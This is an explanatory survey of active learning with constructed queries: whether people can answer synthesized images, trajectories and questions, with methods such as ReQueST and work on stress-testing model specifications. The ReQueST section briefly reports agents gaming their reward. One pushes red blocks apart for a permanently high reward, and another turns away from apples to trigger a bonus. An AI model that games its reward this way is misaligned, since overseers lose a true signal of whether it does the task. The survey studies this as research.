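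The figures have some weaknesses. Wei and colleagues counted an image as dividing people if each of the two digits received at least 10% of the answers. With six answers, a digit passes that threshold if one person chooses it, and that person may have pressed the wrong key. Participants also couldn't answer "not a digit" in the main experiment. Carelessness was a concern too, since Wei and colleagues discarded 154 of the original 400 participants for doing badly on check images.

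Part of the disagreement reflected stable differences between people. A network adjusted to one person's answers predicted that person's other answers about five percentage points better than a network adjusted to the whole group. Wei and colleagues also tested 18 people in a laboratory with images designed to make particular pairs of them disagree. When a pair split between the two intended digits, each person chose the digit predicted for them 12 percentage points more often than with the earlier images. A learner that averages such differences away as random errors may end up with a boundary that none of the people has.

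Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability*, applied a similar method to facial expressions. Their 66 participants saw each face for a fifth of a second and chose one of six emotions. On nearly 80% of the images, at least 60% of the answers named either of the two intended emotions, a lower threshold than the one used for digits. Because the faces were constructed, there is no real person's feeling to check the answers against.

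Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, made pictures between a duck and a rabbit. Instead of mixing pixels, they mixed the numerical codes for the phrases "a duck" and "a rabbit" that steer an image generator. If α is the share of "rabbit" in the mixture, they modelled the probability that someone answers "rabbit" as

P(rabbit) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(α − α₀))),

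where α₀ is the point at which both answers are equally likely and β measures how sharply the answers change. People's α₀ was closer to an even mixture than that of the eight image classifiers in the comparison, and most of the classifiers changed their answers more sharply. On this model people have a boundary, but it is gradual. With β = 20, for example, they would answer "rabbit" 88% of the time at 0.1 above α₀ and 12% of the time at 0.1 below it. A halving search soon reaches mixtures where the answer is close to a coin toss.

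People can nevertheless agree strongly about images on which networks disagree. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used four large, adversarially trained classifiers. They point out that discriminative classifiers learn to separate classes of objects from each other but not from arbitrary patterns, so an unrecognisable image is a poor test of where their boundaries lie. They therefore made 1,008 images with a generator given only the two disputed categories. Sixty people took part, and ten judged each image, choosing between the two labels and marking their answer as certain, hesitating or guessing. The other participants' majority choice predicted a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, while the classifiers predicted it only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time.

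In the second range, the two classifiers always chose opposite labels, so every human answer agreed with exactly one of them and the average over all four classifiers had to be 50%. The range does show that none of the four agreed with people noticeably more often than the others. If the four were a learner's hypotheses, people's answers would count against all of them about equally. A fairer comparison uses 17 other classifiers that weren't used to make the images. They agreed with participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

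People can agree with each other and still be wrong when a question has a factual answer. Prokott, Tamura and Fleming (2021), in *Gloss perception*, searched more than 30,000 computer-generated pictures of objects for ones whose glossiness people misjudge. They ended up with 60 pictures in which people's judgments were unrelated to whether the surface was really glossy, even though observers had been able to flag images with no recognisable object. Such answers are suitable for teaching a learner how things look to people, but they will consistently mislead one that is meant to identify what the surface is made of.

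A learner could avoid many poor questions if it could predict which images people would find ambiguous, but its own uncertainty predicts this poorly. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) compared eight image classifiers with human labels for photographs and facial expressions. Neither the classifiers' uncertainty nor the disagreement between them corresponded closely to disagreement between people. In one set of small photographs, 50.4% of the images had more than one valid label according to people, while the classifiers settled on one. Wei and colleagues found the same with constructed digits, where the correlation between one network's uncertainty and people's disagreement was only 0.08. Training the network on people's answers raised the correlation to 0.74. A learner can therefore learn to predict which questions will divide people, but in this case it needed tens of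 thousands of their answers.

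## Can questions be kept realistic and still separate the rules?

A learner can avoid many unanswerable questions by asking only about inputs that resemble real ones, but this may rule out the questions that best separate its hypotheses. When a formula answers the questions instead of a person, choosing inputs freely greatly reduces the number needed. In *Efficient Active Learning of Halfspaces via Query Synthesis*, Alabdulmohsin, Gao and Zhang (2015) learned a flat boundary in 25 dimensions with less than 3% of the questions needed by uncertainty sampling, which asks about the input the current model is least sure how to label. Methods designed for people to answer try to keep some of this advantage without producing blurred inputs.

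### Searching among pictures that a generator can draw

An image generator turns a short list of numbers, the *latent code*, into a picture. Lang and Baum's search moved through the space of pixels, where most points look like noise or smudges. A search through latent codes reaches only pictures that the generator can produce. With a good generator, the code halfway between those for a 5 and a 7 should produce something that looks handwritten.

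Zhu and Bento (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Active Learning*, tried this on Lang and Baum's kind of task, telling 5s from 7s. They trained a generator against a second network that tried to tell its pictures from real ones. Their classifier computes Wφ(x) + b, where φ(x) is a list of features of the picture x, and its answer depends on whether the result is above or below zero. It is least certain at zero, so the search looks for the latent code z that minimises

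|Wφ(G(z)) + b|,

where G(z) is the picture that the generator draws from z. A person labels the picture, the program retrains the classifier, and the search starts again.

Zhu and Bento tested the classifier on digits from a different collection of handwriting. With 250 labels it got 76.4% right, compared with 67.9% for a classifier trained on 250 randomly chosen real digits and 70.4% for one trained on all 11,000. But when the test digits came from the same collection as the training digits, accuracy began to fall after about 100 labels. Zhu and Bento suspect the search kept producing nearly identical pictures from one stretch of the boundary.

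People still couldn't answer some of the questions. The labellers could not confidently identify most of the generated cats and dogs, so Zhu and Bento switched to cars and horses. Some of those pictures showed neither, and the labellers skipped any they could not distinguish. This keeps guesses out of the training data, but if the skipped pictures are also the ones closest to the boundary, the learner gets no answers where they would help most.

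Yu and Grauman (2019), in *Thinking Outside the Pool*, asked crowdworkers to compare two generated pictures, deciding, for example, which shoe looked sportier or which face smiled more. A separate network learned to choose pairs that were difficult for the current model. Five workers judged each pair, and 17% of the pairs were rejected as illegible. Yu and Grauman then compared a model that had half its labels on generated pairs with one that had the same number of labels, all on real pairs. The model with generated pairs was more accurate on 12 of the 18 attributes, equally accurate on two and less accurate on four. It did worst on open mouths, which the generator drew badly.

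Another version took the labels for generated pairs from the generator's own settings, such as the amount of smiling set for each face, and used all the human labels on real pairs. It did better than the version with human answers about generated pairs on 12 of the 18 attributes, although it also had more pairs to train on. The extra pictures may therefore have helped more than people's answers about them.

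Huijser and van Gemert (2017), in *Active Decision Boundary Annotation with Deep Generative Models*, had people find the boundary directly. Their program draws a line through the latent space at a right angle to the learner's current boundary and turns evenly spaced points along that line into a row of pictures, in which a 0 might gradually become an 8. The person marks where the class changes. One mark replaces a halving search, and the person can see clear examples at the ends of the row while judging the doubtful ones in the middle. The learner then adjusts its boundary to separate the labelled pictures and pass close to the marks.

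Ten people each annotated 30 rows: ten of handwritten digits, ten of house numbers, and ten in which shoes turned into handbags. They saw no change of class in 8 of the 30 rows, and five of these were shoes and handbags, which the generator drew least well. People's marks differed from the average by about four pictures for handwritten digits, one for house numbers and nine for shoes and handbags. In simulations, the method still beat ordinary labelling on all three sets with errors of three pictures, but not with errors of five. The disagreement about shoes and handbags was larger than any error that Huijser and van Gemert simulated. When a person answered the learner's first ten questions, marking rows did slightly better than ordinary labelling on every set, but the difference was statistically significant only for handwritten digits.

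### Staying close to real examples

Latent-space search depends on a good generator. A learner without one can construct an informative input and then ask about the nearest real example in a pool, as in Wang, Hu and colleagues (2015), *Active learning via query synthesis and nearest neighbour search*. A person can nearly always recognise that example, but it may not separate the hypotheses. Suppose the learner constructs a waterbird on dry land, but every waterbird in the pool is in front of water. The nearest real picture will be either a waterbird on water or a landbird on land, and the bird rule and the backdrop rule agree on both. The learner should therefore check that its hypotheses still disagree about the real example before asking about it.

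Awasthi, Feldman and Kanade (2012), in *Learning using Local Membership Queries*, start from a real example instead and change it a little. Their inputs are lists of n yes-or-no entries. A membership query is *r-local* if it differs from some real example in at most r entries. They cite Lang and Baum's failure as a reason for this limit and describe a program that learns to diagnose patients from their records. A record the program invents might be gibberish to a doctor, but a real record with a few changed entries probably wouldn't be.

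Changing just one entry in a record can reveal whether the rule depends on it. Suppose the answer is "yes" when an odd number of certain entries are "yes", and the learner has to find out which entries count. Changing an entry reverses the answer if that entry counts and makes no difference if it doesn't, so the learner can test the entries one at a time. If some answers are wrong at random, it can repeat the comparison on other records and take the majority result. If the learner has only random examples, even a small rate of random errors makes the problem notoriously hard.

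Other rules require larger changes. In a decision tree, the value of one entry determines which entry is checked next. Awasthi and colleagues proved that a learner can find these trees efficiently by changing on the order of log n entries in a record of n entries, provided that the entries vary independently and none is almost always the same. For a record with 1,000 entries, that is about ten changes, up to a constant factor.

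Some of their other proofs use a weaker assumption, that changing one entry never makes a record more than α times rarer. If α is 2, a record with ten changed entries is at most 1,024 times rarer than the original. Real records can violate this assumption. If a program takes the record of a patient who injects insulin for diabetes and changes "diabetes" to "no", a doctor will suspect a clerical error. So changing only a few entries doesn't guarantee a sensible question. Awasthi and colleagues did not test the idea with doctors.

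The method also depends on the learner considering the right kind of rule. In *agnostic* learning, no hypothesis has to fit perfectly, and the learner only has to do nearly as well as the best one. Awasthi and colleagues proved that, in this setting, when all inputs are equally likely, any class of rules that can be learned efficiently using questions with a fixed number of changed entries can also be learned efficiently from random examples alone.

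### ReQueST: putting a price on improbability

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) presents a method that lets the designer decide how much realism to give up. Its questions cover behaviour as well as pictures. The method is called ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization). A *trajectory*, written τ, is a sequence of situations and the actions that lead from one to the next. The user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and the program trains a *reward model* to predict these labels.

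Reddy and colleagues illustrate the need for hypothetical trajectories with the trolley problem, in which a train will hit several people unless the driver diverts it onto a track with fewer people. Suppose that in training one track is always empty or the train is already on the track with fewer people. A rule that minimises deaths and a rule against actively harming anyone then lead to the same actions. They lead to different actions only when the train is heading for the larger group and someone is on the other track. A learner may have to wait a very long time to see such a case.

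ReQueST first records what happens in the environment, without the user, and trains a generative model on the recordings. The generative model includes a *dynamics model*, which predicts the next situation from the current one and the action taken, and it gives p(τ), an estimate of how likely a trajectory is. The program then constructs trajectories, the user labels them, and the program updates the reward model. When the user is satisfied, an agent uses the reward model to plan its actions.

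The reward model consists of several networks trained on the same labels, and the program searches for trajectories with four different objectives, each written J:

- *Uncertainty.* The program looks for behaviour on which the networks disagree. At each step it measures how far each network's probabilities are from the average of all of them (using the Kullback–Leibler divergence) and averages the results.
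- *High predicted reward.* It looks for behaviour that the reward model rates as very good, so that the user can catch mistakes.
- *Low predicted reward.* It looks for behaviour that the reward model rates as very bad, because ordinary data contain few unsafe situations.
- *Novelty.* It looks for behaviour unlike anything the user has already labelled.

Questions built to maximise uncertainty are disambiguation queries, while those built to maximise predicted reward work more like equivalence queries, since the user sees what the current rule recommends and can object.

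For each objective, the program chooses the trajectory that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ).

The number λ sets how heavily a query is penalized for being improbable. Suppose one query has J = 1.0 and log p = −40, while another has J = 0.3 and log p = −10. The first is more informative, but the second is e³⁰, or about ten trillion, times as likely. Their scores are 1.0 − 40λ and 0.3 − 10λ, so the second scores higher once λ exceeds about 0.023. At λ = 0.01 the first query scores 0.6 and the second 0.2, while at λ = 0.1 they score −3.0 and −0.7.

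Reddy and colleagues tried different values of λ on three tasks.

| Task | Difference between training and test | Setting that worked best |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Training has 5 to 9, the test has 0 to 4 | An intermediate λ |
| Navigation on a map | The test starts in the opposite corner, closer to a trap | λ = 0 |
| Car racing | None | "λ = ∞" |

The setting that Reddy and colleagues label "λ = ∞" uses a different search. It selects only the starting situation and the actions, and the dynamics model computes what follows, so the trajectory can't contain impossible jumps.

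In the navigation task, they compared only this setting with λ = 0 and designed the task so that λ = 0 should do better. The agent has to reach a goal without entering a trap. In training it starts far from the trap and can move at most a hundredth of the map's width per step. Each query shows a single step, so a realistic query can show only the area right around the starting point. With λ = 0, the step can end anywhere, including inside the trap. The agent trained on these queries never entered the trap, while agents trained only on situations from the training environment failed 75% of the time.

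Penalizing improbable trajectories doesn't guarantee comprehensible questions. In car racing, the trajectories were incomprehensible even when λ was high. Reddy and colleagues had to start each one from a recorded situation and limit the search further before the queries made sense.

All the users in these experiments were simulated. For digits, another classifier supplied the labels, and in the other two tasks a program looked up the correct label. Such a user can judge an agent that jumps across the map as easily as one that moves normally. The table therefore shows which questions help a learner most when every question gets an answer. People would probably make more mistakes on the stranger questions, which would favour a higher λ, but we can't tell from these experiments how much higher.

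### ReQueST with real people

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the method with paid contractors. The agent moved through a three-dimensional, first-person computer game and had to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate. In one version, it could fall off the edge of the platform. In the other, it could interfere with two red blocks whose distance apart determined its reward.

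Twenty contractors spent a total of 160 hours exploring the game as safely as they could, and Rahtz and colleagues trained a dynamics model on their recordings. Contractors then spent ten hours rating short videos generated by this model. They rated each video by drawing a *reward sketch*, a curve under the video that was high when the agent was close to an apple and at the very bottom when it came too close to the edge or a red block. They rated 500 videos of random actions, then 200 in which the program had chosen actions to make the predicted reward as high or as low as possible.

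In the version with the edge, this led to 3 to 20 times fewer falls than standard reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns by trial and error in the game itself. The standard agent fell more than 900 times even in the best case. Most of the falls with ReQueST were mistakes the contractors made while exploring. When Rahtz and colleagues removed every recording that contained a fall and repeated the whole process, the final agent was about as safe as before. But the safer ReQueST agent performed worse, eating two apples on average while the standard agent ate all three.

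In the version with the blocks, the standard agent learned to push them apart and give itself a permanently high reward. Only the ReQueST agent could do the task, though it still touched the blocks fairly often in the smaller arenas.

These results show that people can give useful answers about constructed behaviour, but the questions were easier than those in Reddy and colleagues' navigation task. Every video started from a recorded frame and followed the dynamics model, as in the "λ = ∞" setting. The program didn't search for videos on which several reward models disagreed. We therefore can't infer from this experiment how people would cope with less realistic questions or with ones designed to separate hypotheses.

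Even these videos were sometimes hard to interpret. Apples flickered in and out of view, and long scenes could turn into a jumble of colours. The instructions told contractors to draw a zero if a video was too blurry to tell what was happening. Zero was also the rating for a clear view with no apple, so the reward model could not distinguish the two cases.

The final agent also exploited a rule that nobody had asked the contractors about. The sketches rewarded being near an apple, so Rahtz and colleagues added a bonus for eating one. The program gave this bonus when the predicted reward rose and then suddenly dropped, and the agent sometimes got it by walking up to an apple and turning sharply away. The search for high-reward videos used only the learned part of the reward, so it was not designed to reveal this behavior.

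Rahtz and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes a person can recognise when behaviour is unsafe or about to become unsafe, which is easy with a cliff edge. They warn that future AI systems may find ways of tampering that people can't recognise, and a more realistic video would not help with that. The method also relies to some extent on near misses, which some tasks don't have. For example, a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor is safe until it lets go.

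### What a limit on realism can rule out

Suppose two rules disagree on only a share δ of the data. A learner that draws real examples will need about 1/δ of them, on average, to find one on which the rules disagree. If δ is one in a million, it needs about a million draws on average and three million for a 95% chance of finding one. The learner has to ask people about only that one example, so this takes them little time, but that many real examples have to exist.

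Rahtz and colleagues had a mild form of this problem. Only about 10 of their 500 random videos showed the agent eating an apple, so δ was about 2%. When contractors used simple labels (good, unsafe or neutral) instead of sketches, the reward model did not learn the task properly from these few examples, and the agent could barely eat one apple consistently.

A constructed query can avoid the wait, even with a penalty on improbable inputs, because the penalty grows only with the logarithm of the improbability. If an input is a million times rarer than a typical one, its penalty is larger by λ × ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8λ, which is 0.14 at λ = 0.01 and 1.4 at λ = 0.1. However, the estimate of p(τ) is least reliable for such inputs, because the generative model was trained on few or no examples of them.

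A strict limit, by contrast, lets the learner ask only about inputs above a certain probability. If all the disputed inputs are below that probability, no permitted question can separate the rules. The learner also gets no warning, since its hypotheses agree on everything it is allowed to ask. If it stops when they agree, it will stop without having ruled out the wrong rule.

Awasthi and colleagues prove that this can happen in an extreme form. For example, a rule for strings of 1,000 0s and 1s can depend on a secret key that is also 1,000 digits long. The rule's answers look random to anyone without the key, except on the 1,000 strings that contain a single 1. For each of those, the answer is a different digit of the key. A learner that can ask about any string therefore needs only 1,000 questions to learn the whole rule. But a typical real example contains about 500 1s, so the learner would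 have to change about 499 digits to reach one of the useful strings. If it may change only a few, it can't learn the rule in any reasonable time. The proof assumes, as is standard in cryptography, that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

This rule is artificial, and the meaning of everyday concepts isn't hidden behind a secret key. But a learner can't tell from its realistic questions alone whether the rules disagree in some important case that those questions don't cover.

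### Do only realistic cases matter?

Such disagreements don't matter as long as future inputs come from the same source and no single mistake is very serious. If two rules differ on one input in a million, choosing the wrong one causes at most one mistake per million inputs.

The experiments support the reply when a model will only be used on the kind of data it was trained on, since strange questions then have little benefit. Reddy and colleagues also tested their digit and navigation models in the original training environment, where ReQueST did no better than asking about real situations and sometimes did worse. Zhu and Bento's constructed digits helped with a new collection of handwriting but eventually hurt accuracy on the old one.

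After the environment changes, δ no longer limits the number of mistakes. Suppose one training picture in 10,000 shows a waterbird on dry land, and the program then moves to a nature reserve where half the pictures do. A program with the backdrop rule would go from one such mistake in 10,000 pictures to one in every two. Eisenberg's adversary deliberately makes this kind of change by moving probability onto the one input that the learner has never seen. In the navigation task, moving the starting point alone sent most of the agents into a trap they had never encountered.

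An agent can also cause such a change by acting on what it has learned. Because it seeks the highest predicted reward, it will head for any situation that the reward model wrongly rates as excellent, even one that almost never arose in training. Early in the navigation task, the reward model had learned that moving up and to the right led to the goal, so it predicted even higher rewards beyond the goal. ReQueST generated a query about the far corner, which the simulated user labelled neutral. Without that query, an agent might have gone straight past the goal. Its own planning would then have made this case common, even though it would have looked unrealistic judging by the training data.

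The reply is still right that a learner can't prepare for everything, since there are endless strange inputs and most will never matter. The useful measure of realism is how likely an input is in the environments where people might use the system, including environments that the system's own actions could bring about. The training data alone isn't enough to estimate this.

### Generators trained on wider data

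In ReQueST, p(τ) keeps questions both comprehensible and close to the generative model's training data. A question can be comprehensible without being close to that data. For example, the training pictures may not include a duck on a football pitch, but anyone can recognise one.

The digit experiment worked partly because Reddy and colleagues trained the generator on all ten digits, while the labelled training digits were all between 5 and 9. The generator could therefore draw a clear 0, even though the learner's environment never contained one. A generator trained only on 5 to 9 might not have been able to draw a recognisable 0. Yu and Grauman's generator was likewise trained on tens of thousands of pictures besides the pairs that people had compared.

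Today's general-purpose image generators take this much further, since they have trained on huge collections of captioned pictures. Many of them are *diffusion models*, which start with random noise and remove it in small steps. A learner can steer such a model by nudging the picture towards a higher J at each step. Ideally, a picture x then appears with a probability proportional to p(x) exp(J(x)/λ). ReQueST's rule would choose the picture that maximizes this function, but p now describes pictures in general instead of one training set. A picture of a waterbird on grass may therefore lose little in realism.

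Recent experiments suggest that people can answer such questions even when they separate hypotheses. People largely agreed on how to label the generated pictures that Reznik and colleagues' classifiers labeled differently, although the participants had only two labels to choose from.

A more direct approach is to estimate whether people can answer a question, instead of using the probability of the input as a stand-in. Wei and colleagues' network for predicting whether people will accept an image as a digit comes close to this. Such a prediction could replace p(τ) in ReQueST's rule, which would then penalize questions that people can't understand but not questions that are merely unusual. This would require many more human answers at the start, and the network would still have to predict reactions to kinds of input that none of those people had seen.

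## Are questions written in ordinary language easier to answer?

A language model can keep a constructed question readable, much as an image generator can keep a constructed picture recognisable. Today's models write so fluently that people rarely have trouble reading their questions, but people may still have trouble answering them. For example, "Does 'waterbird' include a bird that feeds on the shore and nests in woodland?" is clearly worded, but it can be hard to answer because the bird is a borderline case, and better wording wouldn't change that.

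### Sentences built by a program

Text used to be harder to synthesize than images. Any grid of pixel values is at least a picture, but many text classifiers work on lists of word counts, and some lists match no sentence. Others match more than one. *Textual Membership Queries* (Zarecki and Markovitch, 2018) gives the example of "man bites dog" and "dog bites man", which have identical counts.

Schumann and Rehbein (2019), in *Active Learning via Membership Query Synthesis for Semi-supervised Sentence Classification*, solved this by training a network on 1.2 million sentences from film reviews to turn a sentence into 50 numbers and any 50 numbers back into a sentence. A learner then had to separate positive from negative sentences, starting with only "good movie" and "bad movie". It used a halving search to get close to the boundary between the two and asked about the sentences the network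 produced there.

Schumann labelled 500 sentences for each of six methods, and did this three times. Schumann did not know which method had supplied each sentence, and skipped any that were neutral or made no sense.

| Source of the sentence | Skipped | Median time | Median length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated, at scattered points near the boundary | 28.1% | 1.4 s | 4 words |
| Generated, moving step by step along the boundary | 20.9% | 1.9 s | 5 words |
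| Real, nearest to a scattered point | 34.2% | 4.1 s | 9 words |
| Real, nearest to a point in the step-by-step search | 35.8% | 4.1 s | 10 words |
| Real, the one the classifier was least sure about | 39.0% | 4.2 s | 10 words |
| Real, chosen at random | 36.8% | 4.1 s | 9 words |

Schumann skipped fewer generated sentences than real ones, mainly because reviews contain many neutral remarks. The generated sentences took less time to answer mostly because they were shorter. The median times were a little under 0.4 seconds per word for generated sentences and a little over 0.4 for real ones. The nearest real sentences gave the most accurate classifier for a given number of questions, but the generated sentences did so for a given amount of Schumann's time.

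Some of the generated sentences were easy because they weren't borderline. "Absolutely terrible !" and "powerful and moving" are typical of their classes, although the learner had chosen points near the boundary. When Schumann and Rehbein converted the finished sentences back into numbers, the results differed from those points. The network had partly replaced a hard question with an easier one. Another sentence read "the plot is UNK", where UNK marks a word missing from the network's vocabulary, so the word that should have given the verdict was missing. The generated sentences still taught the learner much more than sentences from random points did.

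Zarecki and Markovitch changed sentences directly. Their program starts with ten labelled sentences and replaces a noun, verb or adjective with one of the ten words closest to it in meaning and use. It keeps only changes that preserve the grammar, and searches for sentences that the classifier is unsure about. For example, it changes "I thought Star Wars was really boring" to "I thought Star Wars was really fascinating". Awasthi and colleagues proposed similarly small changes to patients' records, but Zarecki and Markovitch's program changes the text that people read.

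Their main experiments used a simulated labeller, a classifier trained on the whole dataset that labelled 86% to 95% of real sentences correctly, depending on the task. Zarecki and Markovitch added two checks with people in a later version of the paper. In the first, people labelled 500 generated sentences, and the simulated labeller was about as accurate on these as on real ones. In the second, students judged 95% of generated sentences fully comprehensible, compared with 96% of real sentences and 21% of those written by a small neural language model. Replacing the same word repeatedly occasionally produced failures, such as turning "sucked, as expected" into "sucked, as preprogrammed".

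The students only had to say whether they understood a sentence. In one of the five tasks, detecting hate speech and offensive language, the program replaced an insult first with "slob" and then with "bookworm". "Never tell a slob what u up to" is no harder to read than the other two versions, but people could easily disagree about whether it is offensive. The simulated labeller's steady accuracy suggests that such cases were too rare to do much harm in these experiments, but a learner that gets better at finding borderline sentences will produce more of them.

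### Language models as questioners

A language model can write a difficult case when asked for one, without searching through word lists. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, had GPT-4 question people in this way and then predict their decisions. Each of the 388 participants did one of three tasks: which online articles they would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or which strings of text look like valid email addresses.

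Li and colleagues had GPT-4 ask one group of participants about edge cases it made up, another group yes-or-no questions, and a third group open questions, such as what hobbies they enjoy and why. A fourth group wrote a description of their preferences instead. In the article task, two more groups labelled real articles, one group a random selection and the other a varied one. Everyone had up to five minutes and then judged a set of test cases. GPT-4 estimated the probability that each person would say yes to each case. The researchers measured how much, and how quickly, the conversation raised the probability that GPT-4 gave to people's actual answers.

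Neither edge cases nor open questions were best in every task. For email addresses, only edge cases, of GPT-4's three kinds of question, significantly improved its predictions over no conversation. For articles, all three kinds helped, and open questions did especially well compared with labelling real articles. For the loaf of bread, all three were significantly better than no conversation, but not significantly better than a written description. Open questions probably suited articles better than email addresses because people can name the topics they enjoy, whereas rules for email addresses depend on exceptions that few people think of until they see one. The study had only 19 to 31 people per method in each task, too few to establish a general ranking.

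Participants also rated how much effort each method took, on a scale from 1 to 7. They generally found answering questions less demanding than writing a description, especially when they only had to label examples or answer yes or no. Open questions take more effort because people have to work out what is relevant and put it into words.

Descriptions could also be wrong. One participant wrote that an email address "should finish with .com or co.uk" and later accepted "user@domain.edu". In the email task, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with written descriptions than with no information, although this may have been chance. People also overestimated how much they had covered. In the article task, their average rating of their own coverage fell from 5.3 to 3.9 out of 7 after they saw the test cases.

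Participants could write as much as they liked in reply to an edge case, which helped when neither yes nor no was quite right. GPT-4 asked one participant about someone who steals from a large corporation to feed their family but is not in immediate physical need. The participant had no problem with stealing to feed a family but objected to stealing to get back at the corporation. A yes-or-no label would not have recorded this distinction. Another participant accepted an address but called part of it "a bit weird", which is useful to know about a case close to the boundary.

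Talking to GPT-4 did not noticeably change people's views. Those who had answered its questions judged the test cases much as those who had written descriptions did. The comparison uses group averages, so it doesn't show that any one person would give the same answer again. The accuracy scores are limited too, because they apply to whole conversations, in which people were free to avoid questions they found too broad or uncomfortable. A conversation can improve predictions even if some of its questions about edge cases get no useful answer.

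Li and colleagues also tried replacing the people with GPT-4 playing invented characters. The methods that worked well with these characters generally worked well with people too in the article and email tasks, but not in the bread task. Experiments with simulated answers may therefore be least informative about moral cases, where people's difficulties matter most.

### Choosing the question that splits the candidates

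Li and colleagues simply told GPT-4 to ask the most informative question it could. Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, thought that language models might be better at proposing solutions than at judging questions, so they had the model choose a question by comparing solutions. Suppose someone is thinking of an animal and the model has to find out which. At each turn, the model

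1. lists 20 varied animals that fit the answers so far;
2. writes five possible questions;
3. works out the answer to each question for each animal;
4. asks the question that divides the animals most evenly.

The method treats all 20 animals as equally likely, so a yes-or-no question that splits them into two groups of ten has an information gain of one bit, and one that splits them into 16 and four has a gain of 0.72 bits. When Kobalczyk and colleagues used the model's own probabilities instead, the method did worse, because the model gave some animals higher probabilities for no good reason.

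In ten-round games with 15 animals, this method found the right one more reliably than asking the model directly for a good question. The advantage was smaller for GPT-4o-mini, the more capable of the two main models. The method also helped in programming, where a short description of a program can leave its exact behaviour open. There the model could propose an input and an output and ask whether the output was right, or propose only an input and ask what the output should be. The second kind of question was more informative because it allows many answers, but Kobalczyk and colleagues point out that it would take people more effort to answer. At the extreme, the most informative question would list every candidate solution and ask which one is right, so the user would have to examine them all.

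No people answered these questions; GPT-4o-mini played the person thinking of an animal, and a correct program supplied the answers in the programming tests. The theory assumes that every question has exactly one true answer for each candidate solution, and that the answerer always gives it. Kobalczyk and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people may answer wrongly or say "I don't know", but they treat this as unpredictable noise and leave it out. They suggest that a different version could penalize questions with uncertain answers. Their formula already has a term for the cost of getting an answer, but they held it constant in the experiments.

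People's difficulties are probably not random. Suppose the person is thinking of a rabbit and the model asks, "Is it usually a pet?" The question may divide the 20 animals perfectly, but people could reasonably say yes or no for a rabbit. If the model counts rabbits as pets and the person says no, the model will drop rabbits from its list. The same can happen in programming. A program that finds the largest number in a list has to do something when the list is empty, so running the correct program always gives an answer, but the person who asked for the program may never have thought about empty lists.

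### Testing written rules with invented requests

Developers of language models increasingly write documents, often called *model specifications*, that say how their models should behave. The principles in a specification can conflict in cases its writers didn't foresee. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated a very large number of such cases in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*.

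Zhang and colleagues started with 3,307 values that earlier researchers had found in real conversations with Claude models, and drew 150,000 random pairs. For each pair, a language model wrote a request in which the two values conflict, and two variants in which the user clearly favours one side. After removing refusals and incomplete attempts, they had more than 410,000 requests. In one, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve the company's IT costs. The request is easy to understand, but it's less clear what the model should do.

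Twelve models then answered each request. To compare the answers, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale for each of the two values, from 0 for a reply that strongly opposes the value to 6 for one that strongly favours it, and placed every answer on both scales. If r_i^v is model i's score for value v, the disagreement among a group of models M on request x is

D(x, M) = max over v in {v₁, v₂} of the standard deviation of r_i^v across the models i in M.

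For example, if six models score 1 on a value and the other six score 5, the standard deviation is 2. Zhang and colleagues counted a standard deviation of 1.5 or more as high, which means at least two models are three or more points apart. More than 70,000 requests reached that threshold.

This is query by committee with language models in place of simple hypotheses. It works best when one developer has trained all the models to follow the same document, so Zhang and colleagues checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification. In 1.1% of a random sample of the requests, all five models broke the specification or left it unclear whether they had. Among requests on which the models strongly disagreed, the figure was 5.1%. When models respond in very different ways and none of the responses is acceptable, the rules may conflict. For example, one principle is to assume that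 users have good intentions, while others restrict information that could be dangerous, so both helping and refusing can break a rule.

The judges of what the specification required were also language models (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), although Zhang and colleagues examined the judges' disagreements themselves. Across 5,000 responses, pairs of judges agreed 67.5% to 76.8% of the time. Claude 4 Sonnet found a problem in 48.1% of the responses, while the other two each found one in about 36%.

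Some of this agreement would occur by chance. Fleiss' κ (kappa), a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this. It is 0 when judges agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Here the judges agreed about 72% of the time on average. Judges who flagged responses at random, but at the same rates as these judges, would agree about 52% of the time. That gives κ = (0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.42, which Zhang and colleagues call moderate.

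Most of the disagreements Zhang and colleagues examined came from different readings of the specification, not from oversights. One user wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model wrote one. o3 rated this acceptable because the curriculum contained nothing false. Claude 4 Sonnet rated it a breach of the requirement to be factually accurate because it left out well-established theories. The researchers think people would find such points debatable too, but this is a guess until people judge the same responses.

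### Unclear wording or a hard case?

People may disagree about a written question because they understand it differently, or because they understand it the same way but judge the case differently. *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to measure how much of a disagreement comes from wording.

One study asked people whether the first sentence in a pair implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Linguists had identified the pairs as ambiguous and written out the possible readings. Nine crowdworkers first labelled each pair without seeing the readings, and their agreement was barely better than chance (κ = 0.12). They then saw the readings, along with a close paraphrase of the ambiguous sentence, and marked which ones were possible. They accepted the linguists' readings 96.7% of the time and the paraphrase 46.7% of the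 time. Finally, they labelled the pair again under each reading, and κ rose to 0.67.

One of the pairs was "John and Anna are married" and "John and Anna are not a couple". Four workers saw a contradiction and five did not. When the first sentence said that John and Anna are married to each other, all nine saw a contradiction. When it said only that they are both married, none did. A learner that treated the disagreement over the original pair as noise would accept the majority answer, that there was no contradiction. Collecting more votes wouldn't help, because the two groups had interpreted the first sentence differently.

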